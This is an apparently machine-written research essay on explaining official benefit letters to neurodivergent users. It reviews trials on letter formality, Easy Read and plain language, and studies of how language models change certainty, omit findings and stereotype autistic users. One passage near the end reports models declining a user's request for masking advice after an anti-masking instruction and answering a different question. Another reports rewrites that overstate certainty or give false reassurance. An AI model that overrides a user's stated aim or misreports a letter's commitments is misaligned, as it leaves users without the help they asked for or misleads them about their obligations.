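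The researchers divided formality into looks and language. A formal-looking letter has black type in a standard font and no pictures except perhaps a logo. Formal language is impersonal and often more complex. In the first study, 688 people each rated one of four versions of a letter. Compared with the fully informal version, formal looks alone raised perceived formality by 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), formal language alone by 0.24, and both together by 0.85.

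In the first field experiment, a city sent letters to 10,000 businesses asking them to register as local, minority-owned or women-owned. The informal letter was half as long as the formal one, used the owner's name where possible, had a red box around the request, and included the line "Good luck in the new year!" The formal letter was black and white and began "Dear Business Owner". Of the businesses that got the informal letter, 7.3% registered, and the rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for the formal letter. The letters differed in too many ways to tell which feature mattered.

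In the second trial, another city offered 35,172 residents a cheap membership that covered emergency ambulance rides. Some received a colourful flyer and others a conventional letter with a greeting and a signature. Enrolment was 1.8% with the flyer and 0.8 percentage points higher with the letter. The two differed mostly in appearance, but the flyer was also a paragraph shorter and put the most important information first.

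The third experiment gives the clearest evidence about visual design. California's tax agency sent 20,000 low-income households identical wording about a state tax credit, either as a traditional letter or as a flier with colours, banners and boxes. Of the households sent the letter, 3.6% visited the website, compared with 2.8% of those sent the flier. However, no version in the larger set of experiments that included these mailings meaningfully changed how many people claimed the credit, so, as with the Cal Grants, more people took the first step without more of them getting the money.

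The last two studies looked for an explanation. In the first, 584 people imagined receiving a letter. Those told that it came from the government expected it to be more formal, and generally thought it more important to act on, than those told that it came from a charity or a company. In the final study, 1,189 people each read one of the six letters from the field experiments. Only 52% of those who saw an informal letter thought that it came from the government, and the figure was 21 percentage points higher for the formal letters. Readers also found the formal letters more credible and more important, and were less likely to suspect a scam, so a cheerful design may have made some genuine letters look like junk mail.

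Comprehension did not measurably change. Each person answered one question about the letter, and 93.7% of people who read the informal letter and 95.2% of those who read the formal one got it right. This is evidence against a large loss of basic understanding, but the question was too easy to show much more. One question also can't show whether readers understood the deadline, the conditions and the consequences of doing nothing.

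Arispe Tejada and Marino Fages (2025), in *A Comment on "The formality effect"*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main findings. They also found that men were less likely than women to perceive the formal letters as formal, yet formality had a larger effect on men's stated likelihood of acting. Rerunning the analysis checks the calculations and how well they hold up in subgroups, but it does not show that the effect would appear in another country. Linos and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on low trust in government and on people's expectations of official letters.

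### Plain wording and casual tone

These results do not support complicated prose. Plain language makes it easy to work out what a text commits people to, while a casual tone makes the writer sound familiar. "Return the form by 14 March", from the invented letter, is both plain and formal. "Kindly ensure that the completed documentation is furnished no later than 14 March" is formal but not plain. "We'd love to have your form back by 14 March!" uses easy words but turns a requirement into a wish, so a reader who takes it literally could reasonably treat the date as optional.

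None of the three field experiments compared a plain formal letter with a complicated formal one, so their results are compatible with the tax-credit trial, in which simpler material drew more responses, and with the Nevada test, in which a friendly tone added nothing. The best guess is that an office should keep its letters looking official and simplify the text.

An assistant's user has usually already decided to deal with the letter, so they don't need persuading, but they do need to know how serious it is. Text pasted into a chat loses the letterhead and layout that readers in these studies seem to have relied on. So the assistant should probably state who is writing and what may happen if the user does nothing, though the trials did not test this.

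Formality may also have drawbacks that response rates don't measure. The businesses and residents in the field experiments received offers or invitations, but a disability benefit letter can threaten someone's income. Some claimants already fear the office that sends it, like the woman who felt that asking for extra time was begging. Linos and colleagues leave open whether formality changes how respected a recipient feels.

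### Trials with autistic readers

The most relevant trial with neurodivergent people used general reading material instead of letters. Cerga-Pashoja, Gaete and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Reading in Adolescents and Adults With High-Functioning Autism*, tested 153 autistic adults and 90 autistic adolescents in the UK, Spain and Bulgaria. A program called Open Book shortened sentences, replaced idioms and rare words, expanded abbreviations and clarified what pronouns referred to, and clinical staff then edited the output. Each participant read three original and three simplified texts, without being told which was which, and answered multiple-choice questions.

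Adults averaged 13.3 correct answers out of 18 on the simplified texts and 12.0 on the originals. Adolescents averaged 7.8 and 6.6 out of 12. The improvement was statistically significant in every group except the Bulgarian adolescents. The gain is modest but useful, and it comes from a randomised design in which each person read both kinds of text. The questions focused on passages the researchers had identified as obstacles, so the gain across a whole document might be smaller. The paper gives no results for non-autistic readers, who might have benefited just as much.

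Participants also rated the simplified texts as easier, but a person's ratings were almost unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly (the correlation was 0.03 for both kinds of text). A user who tells an assistant that its explanation is clear may still have misread the letter. Asking what the user plans to do, and by when, would be a better check.

About 30 of the participants also had ADHD, too few to show whether simplification helped them differently. Two searches of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no trial of plain-language letters with people who have ADHD or dyslexia, though such trials may exist in other fields, such as education or design research. For now, advice about letters for these readers has to rest on what they say they find difficult and on trials with other people.

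### Easy Read

Easy Read, a picture-supported format for people with learning disabilities (also called intellectual disabilities), goes further than plain language. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies. Many readers and health workers valued the format and reported better understanding or more confidence. But no study showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge or change in behaviour that the researchers could attribute directly to Easy Read.

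The evidence is weak both for and against a benefit. Half the studies included seven or fewer people with learning disabilities, and most had no control group. Two analyses also found that existing documents had an average reading age of 13 to 14, well above the recommended 8. Studies may have failed to find a benefit partly because the documents did not follow the format's own rules.

Buell et al. (2019), in *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification*, tested the wording more directly. They gave 60 adults with learning disabilities a text about food and health, laid out in Easy Read style with pictures. Half received wording at the level of a child of 8 or 9, and half at university level. In each half, some people also had a helper who followed a script to summarise the text, clarify each page and give examples. Neither the simple wording nor the helper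 made a significant difference to the answers. Participants' vocabulary predicted scores much better, accounting for nearly half the variation.

Buell's trial had only about 15 people in each of its four groups and could not rule out a benefit from simple wording. The results were compatible with anything from a loss of one point to a gain of four on a 28-point test. The average participant read at the level of a seven-year-old, so even the simple text may have been too hard. After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, people who had a helper did better with the simple text than with the complex one. This fits other studies that Wilson's team reviewed, in which many participants said they valued a supporter and some found the document alone insufficient. The helper in Buell's trial kept to a script and did not relate the text to the reader's own life, which an assistant could try to do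 in conversation.

Simplifying a document can also change what it commits people to. *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Buell, Pounds and colleagues, 2024) compared five Easy Read texts from England's health department with the standard versions. The Easy Read account of personal health budgets used "have to" and "must" in ways that emphasised restrictions on the reader. An Easy Read leaflet about seeing a doctor used "ask" twice as often as the standard version but left out the opening details about what to write down and bring. Five pairs are too few to show how common such shifts are, but they show that human editors cause them too, not only the language models discussed in the next section.

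### Testing letters with the people who receive them

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told the MP Mohammad Yasin on 14 September 2026 that it regularly tests its written communications to make sure they "continue to meet user needs", according to UK Parliament. It also said they meet version 2.2 of the international web accessibility guidelines, which deal mostly with matters such as colour contrast and whether a screen reader can follow the page. A letter can meet those guidelines and still leave its reader unsure what to do. The department gave no test results and did not describe what the tests measure.

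A useful test can be simple. The department could show a standard letter to claimants who are autistic or have ADHD or dyslexia, and ask them what they must do, by when, and what happens if they don't. With the invented letter, it could ask for the last day to request more time. The answer is 13 March, and anyone who says 14 March has understood most of the letter but would still make the request too late.

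## Explaining an official letter without changing its meaning

The government teams in those trials could change a letter's requests as well as its wording. An assistant explaining a letter can change only the wording, because the office will go by what it originally wrote. The safest approach is to identify the letter's commitments before rewording them. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure below, but studies of how language models alter meaning support parts of it.

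### Working through the invented letter

The assistant first goes through the letter sentence by sentence and notes who must do what, by when, on what condition and with what consequence. For the invented letter, this produces three entries.

| Words in the letter | Who acts | What they do | When, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Return the form by 14 March." | The user | Returns the form | On or before 14 March |
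| "If we do not receive it, we may stop your payments." | The office | May stop the payments | If the form does not arrive |
| "If you need more time, tell us before that date." | The user | Tells the office | By 13 March, if they need more time |

The assistant then looks for exceptions and appeal rights. The only exception here is that the user can ask for more time, and the office hasn't promised to agree. The letter contains nothing about appealing if the payments stop. The assistant should point this out, or the user may conclude that no appeal exists. If the assistant knows the appeal rules from another source, it can add them separately and name that source, so that the user doesn't look for them in the letter.

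The assistant next rewords the letter and marks what is unclear. Besides the doubt about a form posted on 14 March, it is unclear what happens if the form arrives on the 16th, because the office has then received it, but late. "Tell us" could mean a call, a letter or an online message. "May" could mean that the office has the power to stop the payments, or that there is a chance it will. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what can happen when a model picks one reading of a term that has several genuine ones. Its examples are disputed terms such as "hate speech", but an assistant that changes "may" to "might" does the same thing on a small scale, because "might" keeps only the second reading. The assistant can avoid this by leaving "may" unchanged.

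Finally, the assistant puts the original words beside each point. The result might read:

> You must return the form by 14 March ("Return the form by 14 March."). It isn't clear whether it has to arrive or only be posted by then, so sending it early is safer. The office may stop your payments if it doesn't receive the form, but it hasn't said that it will ("If we do not receive it, we may stop your payments."). If you need more time, the office asks you to tell them by 13 March at the latest ("If you need more time, tell us before that date."). It isn't clear how to tell them or whether they will agree. The letter has no information about appealing if your payments stop.

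Even without the quotations, this explanation is about three times as long as the letter. An assistant told to be brief might well cut the doubts first.

### Five kinds of error

An explanation of the same three sentences can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | A faulty explanation | What it could cost the user |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "If you need more time, tell the office." | They ask on 14 March or later and lose the chance of an extension |
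| Added content | "Phone the office if you need more time." | They find phone calls hard, so they don't ask |
| Overgeneralisation | "You can ask for more time with benefit forms." | They count on an extension for a later form that doesn't offer one |
| Changed certainty | "The office will stop your payments if it doesn't get the form." | They panic and send a half-finished form |
| False reassurance | "Don't worry, they'll give you longer if you ask." | They stop work on the form and have nothing to send if the office refuses |

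Some of these errors look like good editing. For example, "By 14 March, return the form or ask for more time" merges the two deadlines. An assistant trying to sound calm may also reduce the letter to "Please send the form back by 14 March", which leaves out the warning about payments, so the user doesn't learn that their income is at risk.

### How often certainty changes

A rewrite can present a possibility as a fact without inventing anything. Nnamdi and colleagues named this problem in a 2026 conference paper, *Epistemic erosion*, and in the subtitle they call it an error class beyond hallucination, the usual word for a model making things up. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, cites the paper as showing that models' summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text.

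*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for detailed rates. Five models reworded single sentences from scientific papers and from radiology reports, in which doctors describe what a scan shows. Another model then compared each sentence with its rewrite and judged which sounded more certain. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual's were, although the human raters agreed with one another only weakly.

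When the models simplified radiology sentences for patients, they changed the certainty in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the model. When they paraphrased scientific findings, they changed it in 37.5% to 64%. Most of the models raised the certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the medical text.

The radiology figures are probably the better guide to official letters, because a scan report, like a benefit letter, concerns one person's case. But Belem and colleagues did not test legal text, and they chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a qualifier such as "suggests". On whole radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, though the researchers have not fully checked this measurement against human judgement. Even a low rate can matter if one of the changed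 sentences is the only warning in a letter.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences repeatedly, working each time from its previous version, it had made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A user who keeps asking for something simpler could also end up with an explanation that overstates certainty, so the assistant should return to the letter each time instead of simplifying its own last answer. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the medical paraphrases, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Haiku. The newest models of late 2026 came out after this test and may do better.

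### What goes missing

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models rewrite 1,200 clinical documents in plain language for patients, then checked whether the findings in the originals, such as a possible pneumonia, were still there and stated with the same certainty. The models kept only 33% to 48% of the findings. Of those, they preserved the original level of certainty in 34% to 39% and stated 43% to 45% as definite.

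Part of the gap between these figures and those of Belem and colleagues probably comes from the method. Du's team favoured documents that expressed many levels of uncertainty. A program searched for the findings by matching words and medical concepts, so it may have missed some everyday paraphrases. About a third of the findings were things the doctor had ruled out, so the results cover more than the loss of words like "possibly". Patients also may not need every finding.

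All three models in the study also wrote summaries for clinicians, which kept more of the findings, and more of their certainty, than the patient versions did. This difference is harder to explain away, and patients are the readers least able to notice what was lost.

Telling a model to keep everything doesn't ensure that it will. Kaliutau asked one to reword short passages of general prose while retaining every fact and qualification. A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible unintended change in 20.

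### Broader claims and new meanings

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, put a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had such a conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3, but only to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. The latest tests date from March 2025, so the figures for particular models are out of date.

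Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that looser wording may be a mismatch of genre, or something close to normal scientific sense-making. That is a fair point about a change of tense in a science summary, but it has less force for a letter about one person's money. "Tell us before that date" applies to one form, and a user who reads it as a general right to extra time is relying on a rule the office never stated. Turning a description into a recommendation also changes the meaning, because "if you need more time, tell us" is not advice to ask for more time.

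Simpler words can also change the meaning. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Accessibility Illusion* (2025) describes a model that simplified "bounded rationality", meaning decision-making with limited time or information, to "limited thinking ability", which is wrong and could offend the reader. When a letter contains an official term, the assistant can keep it and explain it alongside, so that the user still has the term the office will recognise.

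### Asking for accuracy

The wording of an instruction to be accurate seems to affect whether it works. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Du and colleagues gave a more specific instruction, to preserve uncertain statements instead of making them definite. Among the findings kept in the versions for patients, the share with the right level of certainty rose to between 43% and 48%. Belem and colleagues combined a similar instruction with two others, and the rate of changes in certainty in the scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors lowered certainty about as often as they raised it.

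These studies used different models and counted different errors, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests naming the details an explanation must keep, which in a letter are the dates, conditions, exceptions and words such as "may".

Another result from Du and colleagues supports listing the commitments before rewording them. When asked how certain individual snippets were, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level 78% of the time. When it rewrote documents for patients, it kept the right level for only 39% of the findings that remained. The samples differed, but the model was apparently better at identifying a qualifier than at preserving it. With a list made beforehand, the assistant can check its explanation against the original commitments, although models also make mistakes when they check rewrites.

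### Machine-made Easy Read

Easy Read is harder to produce and check than a plain-language explanation, because the writer adapts the content as well as the wording, and the new sentences don't match the old ones one for one. Christiane Maaß directs a research centre for Easy Language, a similar format, at the University of Hildesheim. In her keynote to the *1st Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Easy and Plain Language* (2025), she noted that AI versions can be easier to understand than standard texts but often fall short of human work, especially in the accuracy of their content. Šveřepa and El Amrani similarly complain in *We want to understand the world we live in* that plain-language documents made with AI don't always make sense.

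In a study from the same workshop's proceedings, Pierrette Bouillon, Johanna Gerlach and Raphael Rubino had models rewrite two French-language web pages of the University of Geneva, one about borrowing library books and the other about the conditions for joining a study programme. They aimed for B1, an intermediate level on the European language scale. They chose four of nine models for closer evaluation, including a manual check for missing content, and dyslexic readers then evaluated the best model's output. The researchers concluded that some models could make such pages more accessible, but that others were unsuitable and the choice of prompt made a large difference. Two pages are too few to estimate an error rate, and neither warned readers that they could lose income.

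Even a model that followed the Easy Read rules perfectly might not help. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) points out that little research has tested whether the guidelines work, which fits the weak evidence in the review by Wilson and colleagues. A better test would compare how well intended readers and other people understand the same texts. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) included both groups, with 18 adults recruited through an Austrian programme for people with intellectual disabilities, where autism was among the most common conditions, and 18 people without a cognitive impairment. Only seven of the first group reported reading simplified texts every week, so even the intended audience may not be used to the format.

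### When the assistant knows that the user is neurodivergent

Users may hope to get a clearer explanation by telling the assistant their neurotype. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested how two leading models of the time, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, responded to this information. The 24 questions covered planning, technical concepts, distress, and how to act more "normal". They asked each question with no background, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, or with a profile and instructions on how to adapt. The four profiles covered ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and combined autism and ADHD, and the models produced 576 answers.

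Many of the changes were in format. With a profile and instructions, the answers were about 22% longer and had two more headings on average, and each numbered step was about 13 words longer. The proportion of bulleted lines hardly changed. An earlier master's thesis, *Much Ado about Accessibility* (Chakrabarti, 2024), found that telling older chatbots and search engines that the user was autistic generally made the form of their responses more suitable for autistic readers. Neither study measured whether the answers were correct.

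The substance of the answers changed less predictably. Two language models scored each answer for how far it encouraged masking, and these scores fell by 36% to 44% when the instructions explicitly ruled out such advice. The profile alone made almost no difference to the scores, but it cut words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" from about two per answer to fewer than one for every two answers.

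Gupta and Buryi classify words like "might" as surface style and headings as structure. In an official letter, however, preserving those words should take priority over preserving the headings, because removing a "might" can change a commitment, while new headings need not.

This study doesn't show that the models would cut "may" from an official letter, because they were giving their own advice, which may be clearer without "perhaps you could try". The profiles also stated communication preferences, and one was labelled "Autism-direct", so the models may have been responding to a request for directness more than to the neurotype. No neurodivergent people evaluated the answers. A more relevant experiment would give the models official letters with and without a profile and count the qualifiers they keep. For now, users are probably better off asking for the format they want, such as the deadline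 first, than relying on a label.

The study's instructions also told the models to start with the easiest step, which could push a letter's deadline down the page. They also told the models to acknowledge the user's experience briefly before giving advice, and the judges' scores for this improved considerably. Acknowledgement can become false reassurance, which none of these studies measured. For example, an assistant can say "letters like this can be stressful" without promising anything, but if it says "you won't lose your payments", it makes a promise that only the office could keep.

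### What every explanation leaves out

One could object that anyone who simplifies a letter has to decide what matters in it, and that people who struggle with the original are poorly placed to question that decision. Human editors may not choose fairly either, since the Easy Read texts that Buell, Pounds and colleagues examined were often less empowering and less inclusive than the standard versions. If every explanation omits something, calling one faithful may only hide the fact that someone chose what to leave out.

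Someone does have to choose what to leave out when explaining a long letter, but some omissions do much more harm than others. A user can miss out on an extension because the explanation left out "before that date". Omitting a paragraph about how the office stores personal data will rarely change what they have to do this week.

A layered explanation makes the choice easier to reverse. The top layer contains what the user must do, the dates, and what may happen if they don't act. The second layer has the remaining conditions, exceptions and appeal rights, and anything that is unclear. The letter stays in view, with its words next to the points they support. Kaliutau similarly recommends keeping the original phrase next to the edited sentence in scientific editing. In one of his examples, an AI editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A reader can easily spot the change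 when both phrases are in view, but would have no reason to suspect it after seeing only the edited one.

Layered explanations have drawbacks too. Some users will read only the summary at the top, so an exception with its own deadline belongs there, even if it makes the summary longer. A dyslexic user may not want to read everything twice. Quotations can also make users trust an explanation too much. A program can catch a misquotation by searching the letter for the words, but it can't as easily catch a wrong explanation of a correctly quoted sentence.

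Quotations also don't show what the assistant left out, since they accompany only the points it chose to include. The assistant could therefore list any parts of the letter it has not explained. This is easy when the letter has three sentences. For a six-page decision, it could add a line such as "I haven't explained pages 4 and 5, which show how the office worked out the amount", and the user could then decide whether to ask about them.

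## Finding out what the user means

An assistant can rarely ask the official who wrote a letter to explain it, but it can ask the user what they meant if their draft reply is unclear. Answering takes effort, though, and many people use an assistant to save effort, so it matters how well the assistant can guess what they mean.

### What people use assistants for

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr by people who identified themselves as autistic. The researchers labelled the benefits that users described, and 86 of the 239 labels concerned translation between autistic and neurotypical ways of communicating. Users pasted in other people's messages to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings, and they had ChatGPT soften their own blunt drafts, in one case "to sound less like an AI".

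Another 58 labels concerned starting tasks, summarising dense text and organising jumbled thoughts. "I put the rambles of my autistic brain in there," one user wrote, "and it makes it make sense." Others used ChatGPT to calm down or to vent without annoying anyone. Users may therefore give an assistant text they want to send mixed with text in which they are only thinking aloud, without marking which is which.

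Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, covered more conditions. They collected about 55,000 posts, comments and replies from Reddit communities and closely read 1,653 entries about autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety. They found 20 uses in five areas: emotional well-being, mental health support, communication with other people, learning, and work. Some users complained that the responses were too neurotypical and did not capture how they thought. Others, who had difficulty reading and writing, found text-only chat hard to use. Only 441 entries came from the dyslexia communities, so the study provides less evidence about dyslexic users than about autistic users or those with ADHD.

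Researchers have also built tools for particular groups. Haroon and colleagues describe LaMPost, which helps dyslexic adults write emails by outlining ideas, suggesting subject lines and edits, and rewriting passages they select. According to Gupta and Buryi, LaMPost interested its early users but showed the limits of the language models available at the time. Letting the writer select a passage is still a good idea because it reduces how much the assistant can misunderstand. Haroon and colleagues also describe TwIPS, a messaging app that helps autistic people interpret the tone of a message and express their own.

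Little of this research concerns institutions. None of the five areas in the Reddit study is about dealing with public agencies, though individual posts may be. Ma's team reports no theme about benefits or official forms, and most of its examples come from work and personal life. People who post about ChatGPT are probably more comfortable with writing and technology than many who struggle with forms.

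An older study of office life is slightly more relevant, since some of its participants had asked their employers for adjustments and been refused or ignored. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic adults discuss their own communication problems at work with two chatbots. One ran on GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student typing the replies. Nine participants preferred GPT-4. On average, participants rated how well it understood them at 6.05 out of 7, compared with 4.75 for the student.

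Those ratings measure whether people felt understood. A job coach who read the conversations thought much of GPT-4's advice matched her own, but that it often assumed a neurotypical user and a cooperative boss. For example, it recommended being approachable, which she pointed out can be hard to interpret without an explanation. Only two participants had told the chatbot they were autistic, and they still received such advice, though less often. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but users of newer assistants can still mistake a fluent guess for understanding.

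Some users worry about losing their own voice. Of the 50 labels Ma and colleagues applied to risks, 16 concerned ChatGPT replacing a person's natural way of communicating. One user could no longer send an email without it, and wrote that "it wasn't me interacting with people". Two of Jang's participants were reluctant to use a chatbot in a conflict because they wanted their own voice to come through. Counts of labels don't show how many users feel this way, and Ma's team presents its analysis as preliminary. But these users were describing messages that had worked socially, so a recipient's good reaction doesn't show that the message said what the sender meant.

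### How assistants misread direct writers

Haroon's team used 300 two-line dialogues to test how GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, judged direct and literal speech. In a third of them, the first speaker hinted at something and the second answered only the literal question. The second speaker took a figure of speech literally in another third and gave a blunt opinion in the rest. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and an autistic co-author and two autistic advisers revised them.

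The researchers then asked GPT-4o which speaker, if either, needed to improve their communication. They asked in four ways: with no background, with a statement that one speaker was autistic, with an instruction to "take a neurodiversity-informed stance", and with both additions. The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which GPT-4o found fault only with the direct or literal speaker.

| Added to the prompt | Literal answer to a hint | Figure of speech taken literally | Blunt opinion |
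|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both | 12% | 1% | 53% |

GPT-4o hardly ever blamed the speaker who had hinted or used the figure of speech. With both additions, it almost stopped criticizing literal replies but still faulted more than half of the blunt opinions. Mentioning autism alone made no statistically significant difference to how it judged the blunt opinions. "Why are you asking again?", from the invented draft, is most like these opinions, where the extra information helped least.

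Some of these verdicts were correct. In one dialogue, someone thinking of taking up photography hears "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up." Many people would find that unkind, whatever their neurotype. The study had no human judges for comparison, and asking the model who needs to improve encourages it to find fault.

GPT-4o's explanations are more worrying than its percentages. It sometimes described a speaker who had taken a figure of speech literally as "intentionally joking" or deflecting on purpose. The same misreading led to some of its favourable verdicts. When one speaker said that a woman had a sharp tongue, the other asked whether she should be careful not to cut herself. GPT-4o suggested no improvements because it interpreted the question as a witty play on words. An assistant that makes this mistake with the invented draft could treat a sincere question as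 sarcasm.

Telling a model that someone is autistic can also introduce new assumptions. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four students doing a group assignment. They ran the simulation 120 times, labelled one student autistic in each run, and questioned the characters after each conversation. The autistic characters said 76% of the time that they had difficulties because their partner was not autistic, while the other characters said 35% of the time that they had difficulties because their partner was autistic. The non-autistic characters said 77% of the time that they had treated the autistic character differently. Yet the autistic characters rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10 on average, and some expressed gratitude for the help.

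Park and colleagues conclude that the model associates autistic people with social dependence. The same model wrote every character's answers, and several of the questions mentioned autism, which probably encouraged answers about it. The simulation therefore shows a stereotype in the model's fiction but doesn't establish how the model would respond to a real user. If the stereotype did carry over to real conversations, an assistant might treat an autistic user's complaint as a request for support.

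Advice is closer to what real users ask for. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 345,000 responses from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?" Each scenario related to one of 12 stereotypes about autistic people. To check the scenarios, the researchers had the user claim either the stereotyped trait or its opposite and looked at whether the advice changed. They then compared the advice given to users who did and didn't disclose autism.

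Disclosing autism made most of the models more likely to advise the user to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. In one confrontation scenario, a stranger bumps into the user in the street and doesn't apologise. That is very different from writing to a benefits office, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with official complaints. But a user who mentions autism while asking whether to complain could also be steered towards letting the matter drop. Of the 11 autistic people Wohn's team interviewed, some found the cautious advice supportive and others found it infantilising, so an assistant can't assume that a user who mentions autism wants to avoid conflict.

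There is much less research on how models portray people with other conditions. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zhang (2025) compared language models' accounts of ADHD with first-person accounts from ADHD communities and found several recurring distortions. This is weak evidence about letters, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to autism.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these studies, so the percentages above may well have changed. The most recent models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Gupta and Buryi's study, and no published audit seems to cover the leading models of late 2026.

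Gupta and Buryi's study also shows how a well-meant instruction can lead a model away from what the user asked. In one test question, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without any background, both models gave practical advice on how to do that. When the researchers told them not to encourage masking, both rejected the aim, and one answered that the user needed "a translation system" instead. This may well be better advice, but it doesn't answer the user's question. An assistant with similar instructions might resist writing a conventional, polite letter for a claimant who asks for one, even though the claimant may have good reasons for wanting it.

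### Several meanings of one question

In the invented draft, "I told you this last year. Why are you asking again?" could be a sincere question or a complaint. Jang's participants give some reason to think it could be sincere. All 11 had found it hard to get enough clarity at work, and eight felt self-conscious about needing more clarification than their neurotypical colleagues. One said asking for specifics made her look as if she didn't know what she was doing, when she just needed "better descriptions".

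The user could also mean both, since a person can be annoyed at having to repeat themselves and still want to know why. Or they may have been venting, as some people in Ma's study did, without intending to send that part to anyone.

If the user is sincerely asking a question, the assistant could write "I told you this last year. Please tell me why you are asking again." If they are complaining, it could write "I told you this last year, and I am unhappy that you are asking again." If they mean both, it could use the first version and add that they are unhappy about being asked again. If they were venting, the assistant should leave out the request for a reason, but the first sentence may be worth keeping because it points the office to an earlier record.

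That first sentence is also ambiguous, which may matter more than the tone. "This" could mean that the user needs their sister to phone before they eat, or that it happens about four days in seven. Suppose last year's form listed two days in seven. The user may have meant only that they had already told the office about the phone calls, which would be true. But if the assistant writes "I gave you the same figures last year", the user's message becomes false, and the office can check it against the old form. A tactful assistant could miss this if it concentrates only on the annoyed question.

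Before asking anything, the assistant should use what it already has. A user who began with "help me complain about this" has already said what they want. One who wrote "help me fill in this form" is less likely to want a formal complaint, though they still might. The letter may also explain why the office is asking again. The invented letter doesn't, but the assistant could tell the user that offices sometimes repeat a question to check whether a condition has changed. It should present this as a common reason, not as this office's reason. The user might then drop the question or still want the office to answer it.

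### When a question is worth asking

Jang's study gives the most direct evidence on how neurodivergent people react to an assistant's questions, although it was not designed to test this. GPT-4 tended to assume the context and answer immediately, while the student often asked for more information first. GPT-4's assumptions worried four of the 11 participants. The student's questions, and the longer exchanges they led to, put off seven. Two people were in both groups, so the same person can dislike both wrong assumptions and the questions that would prevent them.

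Follow-up questions took unusually long in this study, however. In the first six sessions, the student took an average of 189 seconds to reply, and conversations were limited to ten minutes, so one follow-up could use about a third of the time. An assistant that responds in seconds would remove most of the waiting, but users would still have to make the effort of thinking of an answer. With 11 participants and one person asking the questions, the study can't show how many questions are too many, and no larger study of neurodivergent users seems to have examined this.

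Without better evidence, a rough calculation can help decide when to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, and *q* the probability that the user would notice a wrong guess in the draft and correct it. Let *L* be the harm if the wrong letter goes out, and *c* the trouble of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

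(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*.

The left side is the expected harm to the user if the assistant doesn't ask. Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of guessing right, and the user has a 50% chance of catching a wrong guess. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.5 × *L*, or 0.2*L*, so asking is worthwhile if the harm from the wrong letter would be more than five times the trouble of the question. Starting a formal complaint by accident probably meets that test, but choosing the wrong greeting doesn't. The formula leaves out the work of correcting a bad draft, so asking is slightly more worthwhile than the formula implies.

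An assistant can only estimate these quantities, but it can avoid some predictable errors. It may overestimate *p* for direct writers, as GPT-4o did when it treated possibly sincere remarks as jokes. *q* may be low for a user who is exhausted by the form or finds rereading difficult, but it rises if the assistant points out the doubtful phrase. *c* varies between people and probably rises with each question, so the assistant should first ask the one that could prevent the most harm.

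In the invented draft, "about four days in seven" is clear, so the assistant can copy it without asking. If the assistant wants to mention last year's figure, it should ask whether that figure was the same, or it can avoid the issue by keeping the user's word "this". It is worth asking the user one question about the purpose of "Why are you asking again?" The assistant probably doesn't need to ask about "I can cook pasta", as long as it tells the user if it adds a "but" after it.

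Gupta and Buryi gave the models stricter instructions, telling them to "decide and act" rather than ask clarifying questions when the user had given them enough to proceed. This would spare users some effort, but a model that has misread a sentence may still conclude that it has enough to proceed. The researchers did not count clarifying questions, so their results don't show whether the instruction reduced them or led to worse guesses. It would probably be safer to tell the assistant what to ask about, such as whether the user wants to complain and any fact the office could check against its records.

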